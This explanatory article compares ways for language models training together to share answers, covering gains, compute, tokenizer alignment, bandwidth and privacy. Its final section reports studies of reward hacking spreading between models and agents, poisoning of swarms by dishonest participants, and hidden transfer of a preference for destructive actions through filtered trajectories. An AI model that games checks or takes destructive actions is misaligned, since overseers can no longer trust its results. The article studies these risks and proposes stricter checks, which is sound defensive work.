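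Amico and colleagues conclude that mid-capacity models benefit most, but their evidence comes from two models of nearly the same size, which isn't enough to establish this. Nodes in the trial also chose borrowed answers at random, without the filter, and the researchers suspect that better selection would help stronger models too. Until someone tests that, the trial gives little reason to expect a gain for a model that already outperforms most of its peers.

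### Three ways to use a peer's answers

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* compares three ways for models training at the same time to share experience. Every model answers the same prompts, so their results are comparable question by question. For example, model B might fail all eight attempts at a question that model A gets right in two of its eight.

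With pooled rollouts, B trains on all sixteen answers using the GRPO loss and computes advantages over the whole pool. The mean reward is 0.125, so each of A's correct answers has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has one of −0.38. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two models.

**Pooled reward statistics.** B trains only on its own answers but judges them against the pool:

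A = (r − pool mean) / pool standard deviation

Each of B's failures now has an advantage of −0.38 instead of zero. This makes B less likely to repeat them but gives it no example of a solution. Another pair of correct answers from A, with different text, would produce the same update. In practice, B mixes the pooled advantages into its own with a factor of 0.2.

**Gated successes.** B trains on its own answers as usual. If all of them are wrong and a peer has a correct one, y*, B adds a term that makes this answer more probable:

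Loss = GRPO loss − λ × log π(y* | prompt)

The experiments set λ to 0.1 and averaged the logarithm over the answer's tokens. If B has any correct answer of its own, the extra term is zero.

The gate opens less often as B improves. It opens with probability (1 − p)ᴷ × [1 − (1 − q)ᴷ], where K is the number of answers per model and p and q are the success probabilities of B and A. For K = 8 and q = 0.3, this is 63% when p is 0.05 and 5% when p reaches 0.3, matching A.

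In a sample of 256 mathematics problems, the gate opened on only 9 for one model and 7 for the other. Both models failed on 61 problems, so sharing between them could not supply a correct answer to those. In a pool of three models, the gate opened for 9% of mathematics problems and 31% of questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Gated sharing can therefore help most when the models fail on different questions.

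### Models with different tokenizers

Model A might divide the word "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm", while B divides it into "alg" and "orithm". B can still train on a gated success by decoding A's answer into text and encoding it again with its own tokenizer. Pooled reward statistics are only numbers, so tokenizers don't matter. Pooled rollouts are harder because the importance weight requires A's probability for each of B's tokens, and A never computed probabilities for "alg" or "orithm".

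The Mutual Reinforcement Learning system adds up A's log-probabilities within each word and divides the sum equally among B's tokens for that word. If A splits a word into three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4, the total is −1.2, and if B splits the same word into two tokens, each gets −0.6. This preserves the probability of the word but not how it was distributed among A's tokens.

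The method uses spaces to find words, which fails for Chinese because a whole sentence may have no spaces. The relative error for Chinese exceeded 120%, but aligning the text character by character reduced it to at most about 1%.

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* avoids aligning tokens by using one weight for the whole answer. The weight is the ratio of the two models' average per-token probabilities for the answer, each calculated with that model's own token count. On mathematical solutions averaging 700 tokens, the Qwen and Llama token counts differed by only 4%.

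### Accuracy and extra computation

The main comparison in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model wrote five answers per problem. The extra computation is measured in tokens, as a multiple of the shared batch of answers:

| Method | What the peer sends | Extra computation |
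|---|---|---|
| Pooled rollouts | All answers, with token probabilities | 1 rollout |
| Pooled reward statistics | Rewards | 0 |
| Gated successes | One correct answer when the receiver has none | 0.0065 of a rollout |

Pooled rollouts take the most compute because the receiving model has to calculate its own probabilities for every shared answer. Gated successes added 21,168 tokens to a batch of 3.2 million.

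Gated successes also gave the best average accuracy. They raised the two models' scores by 17.9 and 25.3 percentage points over the untrained versions, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 points for ordinary GRPO. Pooled reward statistics gave results close to or slightly above ordinary GRPO, while pooled rollouts lowered the average.

The experimenters ran each configuration only once, so the one-point advantage on the first model may be due to chance. The 3.8-point advantage on the second is more convincing, but it also needs repeating.

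In another experiment, the two models first trained alone and then learned from each other's correct answers by ordinary fine-tuning. They scored 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than with GRPO alone. The study attributes this to fine-tuning on every problem, including those the receiver could already solve, and to not applying a GRPO update at the same time. But the fine-tuning also used a learning rate twenty times as high and changed only a small set of added parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

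Gains were much larger when Llama-3.2-3B trained with Ministral-3B, a model from another family. On several question-answering tests, training with gated successes gave scores 10 to 30 points higher than GRPO alone after 50 steps. Several untrained models scored low on these tests because the checker accepted only answers in an exact format. A peer's correct answer also shows the format, so part of this gain may be the same effect that Amico and colleagues saw in their swarm.

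### Why pooled rollouts did worst

When models generate long answers in different styles, the importance weights vary widely. Clipping the weights reduces this variance but adds bias. Even between the two Qwen models, about 10% of answers contained at least one token with a weight above 10, compared with 20% between Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The weaker model had the most trouble because it would rarely have generated many of the borrowed answers itself.

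Results were worse without the correction, when the receiver treated borrowed answers as its own. Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy fell from 69% to 58%, and Qwen3's peaked near 54% and then declined to 46%.

An example from the appendix, with numbers filled in, shows how training on a peer's answers can make a learner less accurate. Suppose the correct answer is 12. The learner answers 12 with probability 0.33, 15 with probability 0.63 and 20 with probability 0.04. Its peer nearly always answers 20. If the learner treats the peer's answers as its own, it mostly learns to avoid 20, which it rarely gives anyway. The probability removed from 20 goes mainly to 15, the learner's usual mistake, and the probability of 12 falls. With exact importance weights, the update would on average raise the probability of 12.

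SAPO doesn't make this correction either, yet its models improved. Its eight models started as identical copies and trained on overlapping data, so their policies probably stayed closer together than those of two different Qwen models. SAPO's result may therefore not carry over to swarms that mix different models.

Pooling rollouts can work between different models if the receiver adjusts for their abilities. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* makes this adjustment using each model's average reward. If the receiver averages 0.3 and its peer 0.6, the receiver halves the peer's rewards when computing the baseline, the average that answers are judged against, because the baseline should reflect the receiver's own expected reward. It then doubles the advantage of the peer's answers, so it learns more from a stronger peer. Clipping also caps the weight of a borrowed answer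 at 1.

The study trained pairs of models and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics tests. All trained versions in this table use GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one importance weight per answer, or build on it:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 78.9% |
| Alone | 68.4% | 79.9% |
| Alone, twice as many answers | 69.1% | 79.9% |
| Plain pooling | 58.3% | 69.1% |
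| Pooling with adjustments | 75.5% | 81.8% |

Plain pooling left both models worse than before training. With the adjustments, both did better than a model trained alone on twice as many of its own answers. The gain for Qwen3-4B looks smaller when compared with ordinary GRPO, which reached 71.7% alone.

The advantage of gated successes in Mutual Reinforcement Learning is therefore over pooling rollouts without these adjustments. Neither study tested the other's best method. A builder could start with gated successes, which have fewer settings and add almost no overhead, and try adjusted pooling if the gate rarely allows sharing.

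### Text is much smaller than weights

Answers sent as text use very little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, eight answers of 700 tokens each take up about 22 kB. A model with 0.5 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 1 GB, about 45,000 times as much. Even eight answers of 30,000 tokens each would take up only about 1 MB.

In SAPO's best configuration, each model generated 32 answers per round. If the answers averaged 700 tokens, each model would send about 90 kB per round and 180 MB over all 2,000 rounds, less than a fifth of the size of its weights. Adding a four-byte probability for every token would double these amounts. Unlike robots with cameras, language models can therefore usually broadcast every answer and let the receivers choose which to use. The receiver's computation limits sharing more than network bandwidth does.

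### What the rollouts disclose

A node in SAPO discloses the questions it trains on, the reference answers, its own model's answers and the method for checking them. None of this is sensitive for generated puzzles, but a hospital's question might contain a patient's history, and the reference answer might be the diagnosis. Removing the question might not protect the patient, because the model's answers can repeat details from it. Because nodes send the text unchanged, the exchange cannot satisfy differential privacy.

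Pooling reward statistics discloses much less than sharing rollouts, since the models exchange only scores. But the models must all use the same prompts, so this helps only if their owners are already allowed to see those prompts.

A rival in the swarm can also train its own model on the shared answers and gain some of the sender's skill. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is a standard way to make smaller models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. OpenAI and other US developers have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models.

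Such restrictions are hard to enforce in an open swarm. SAPO accepts answers from any compatible source, including people, so a participant could submit text from a commercial model and every receiver might train on it. The records in Mutual Reinforcement Learning include the source of each answer, which lets a builder exclude models whose licences forbid this use, but only if senders label their answers honestly.

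### Could cheating spread through shared rollouts?

A model can engage in reward hacking, which means earning a reward without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected output. A receiver that checks borrowed answers with the same program will reward the same cheating answers. GRPO then reinforces every token in a rewarded answer, including any that did not help solve the problem. Blagoev and colleagues showed that dishonest participants can exploit this reinforcement to spread unwanted behaviour through answers that still earn the full reward.

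Gated sharing could make honest mistakes of this kind worse, because it selects problems that the receiver cannot solve. Suppose a peer cheats successfully on 2% of its attempts, regardless of difficulty. Cheats would make up about 3% of its rewarded answers on an easy problem that it solves honestly 60% of the time, but two thirds of them on a hard problem that it solves honestly only 1% of the time.

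None of the sharing experiments measured whether this happens. The closest large study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that only a forbidden trick could pass it. Agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time instead of cheating.

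These agents saw their teammates' work, but their weights never changed. The effect seemed to depend largely on what was in the agent's context. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Training could write the habit permanently into the weights, but Vaid describes the effect of an accepted cheat in a training set as an open problem.

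Vaid's results for rejected cheats may not carry over to training either. Agents often copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In GRPO, a rejected cheat gets no reward and has a negative advantage whenever another answer in the group succeeds, so training would discourage it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found that cheating passes between agents through code, shared memory and written plans, but again the receiving agents picked it up from what they read.

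Distillation studies come closer to shared training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model learned only from number sequences produced by its teacher, a copy trained to cheat at chess. The student then cheated more at chess, while students in the control groups did not. But both models had the same starting weights, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the text. A swarm that exchanges only text between different models may be less prone to this effect.

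Filtering the text of trajectories doesn't always prevent unsafe behavior from passing to the students. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on the trajectories of an agent that preferred destructive actions, after removing visible examples of such actions. An additional check by a language model removed only one of 1,200 trajectories, and the preference still passed to the students. The average transfer was 41.8% with the check and 35.5% without it, but results varied too much between random seeds to show that the check increased transfer.

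In contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that filtering worked when the experimenters could reliably identify cheating. They removed every cheating trajectory from the data for an initial round of fine-tuning, and cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. This required a way to tell whether an answer had solved the problem or only passed the check.

A builder who shares rollouts should therefore test borrowed answers with a stricter program than the one that computes the reward, such as a set of hidden tests. With gated successes, this adds little computation because only a small fraction of the answers needs the extra check. It also helps to compare how often models cheat when they train together and when they train alone, since a cheat that spreads to all of them could raise the reward and go unnoticed.
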